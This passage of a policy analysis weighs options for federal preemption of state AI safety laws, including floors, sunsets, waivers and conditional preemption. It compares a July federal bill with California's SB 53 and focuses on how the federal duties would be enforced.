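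| Sunset on preemption | The states' chance to act later | Years without new state rules, then uncertainty for companies |
| Acceptance of equivalent compliance | State enforcement, with less duplicate paperwork | Differences between the rules remain |
| Waivers for individual states | Stricter rules that a federal agency approves | States depend on that agency |
| Preemption that waits for federal rules | State rules until replacements are working | Companies face both sets of rules for a time |

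Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether a state law is more protective, as Broadband Breakfast notes. If Congress left that decision to the Commerce Department, an administration opposed to state regulation could find very few state laws protective enough. It would be safer for states if courts applied a written definition, though companies would wait longer for answers. A floor's cost to companies depends on what the state rules require. A developer can satisfy several reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest, but combining two audits that cover different questions is harder.

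Narrow preemption gives companies more certainty if Congress says exactly what it is displacing. Exceptions are a less reliable way to protect states. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock, 2025) finds very little agreement among experts about what “generally applicable” means, although most preemption proposals depend on the phrase. A state could judge whether its law would survive more easily with a short list of displaced subjects than with a long list of exceptions.

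A sunset clause would help most if it ended only the preemption and left the federal duties in force, though Congress has usually extended preemption when companies wanted it. AI changes so quickly that one year of preemption would protect states much better than three, but it would give companies little time to benefit from a national rule.

California already lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirements by complying with equivalent federal ones, and it could do the same for safety frameworks without an act of Congress. A developer would file one framework with the federal government, and California could still punish the developer for breaking the promises in it. This approach works best when federal and state rules are nearly identical, but companies then have the least reason to demand preemption.

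The FDA approved only 22 waivers for state rules on medical devices in twenty years. The Clean Air Act is more generous because the EPA must let California set its own emission standards for new cars unless it finds one of a few specified grounds for refusal. But in 2008 the EPA refused to let California limit greenhouse gases from cars. It agreed in 2009, withdrew a later waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022. Frontier developers would struggle to plan around a rule that changed with each president. An administration that called Utah's modest bill "unfixable" would also be unlikely to approve anything stricter.

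The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, praised the FRONTIER Act but asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements were ready. That delay would prevent a gap like the one that followed when Congress displaced Vermont's food-labeling law, and would give companies a reason to want the federal rules finished.

Congress could apply the condition separately to each subject. Federal incident reporting might begin within six months, while a working market for outside assessors could take years to develop, so state reporting laws would end long before state audit laws. A hostile administration could rush out a weak rule just to end the stronger state ones, so the condition should also specify what an adequate federal rule contains.

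### When a federal law replaces state rules and when it supports them

A federal law that bars states from regulating a subject weakens protection if it requires less of developers than the state rules it displaces, or if nobody enforces it. The July bill would mostly avoid the first problem, because its duties are generally at least as demanding as California's. The greater risk is that those duties would go unenforced.

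The bill could leave Californians less protected than they are under SB 53, even though its requirements look stronger. Suppose it passed as introduced, courts held that it displaced SB 53, and the Commerce Department did as little as the law allowed. A developer would still have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. But if the developer published two vague pages, California's attorney general could no longer sue under SB 53. He could sue under the federal act only after the state had opted in, and the department might never write the rules for doing so.

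The same federal duties could support the states with one small change, which is to let state attorneys general enforce the act from the day it takes effect, without waiting for federal regulations. They could then enforce it even if federal officials lost interest. Enforcement is the part of a bill that sponsors can most easily leave to an unwilling agency, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, asks that any preemption come with "meaningful and enforceable federal protections".

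People in states with no frontier law would gain something in either case, though less than it may seem. Spam and food labelling laws mostly protected people in the states that had them, but a safety framework that a developer posts online because of SB 53 is as easy to read in Texas as in California. A federal duty to publish would therefore give Texans little new information unless it also required more informative disclosures. Incident reports, however, go to state agencies, so officials in Texas may never hear about an incident that a company reports in California.

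In the long run, the law's effect depends most on whether anyone can tighten the rules without another act of Congress. If federal law set only a floor, any state could. Under the July bill, tightening them would depend largely on a federal official, and if that official did nothing, a state could not require developers to disclose more.
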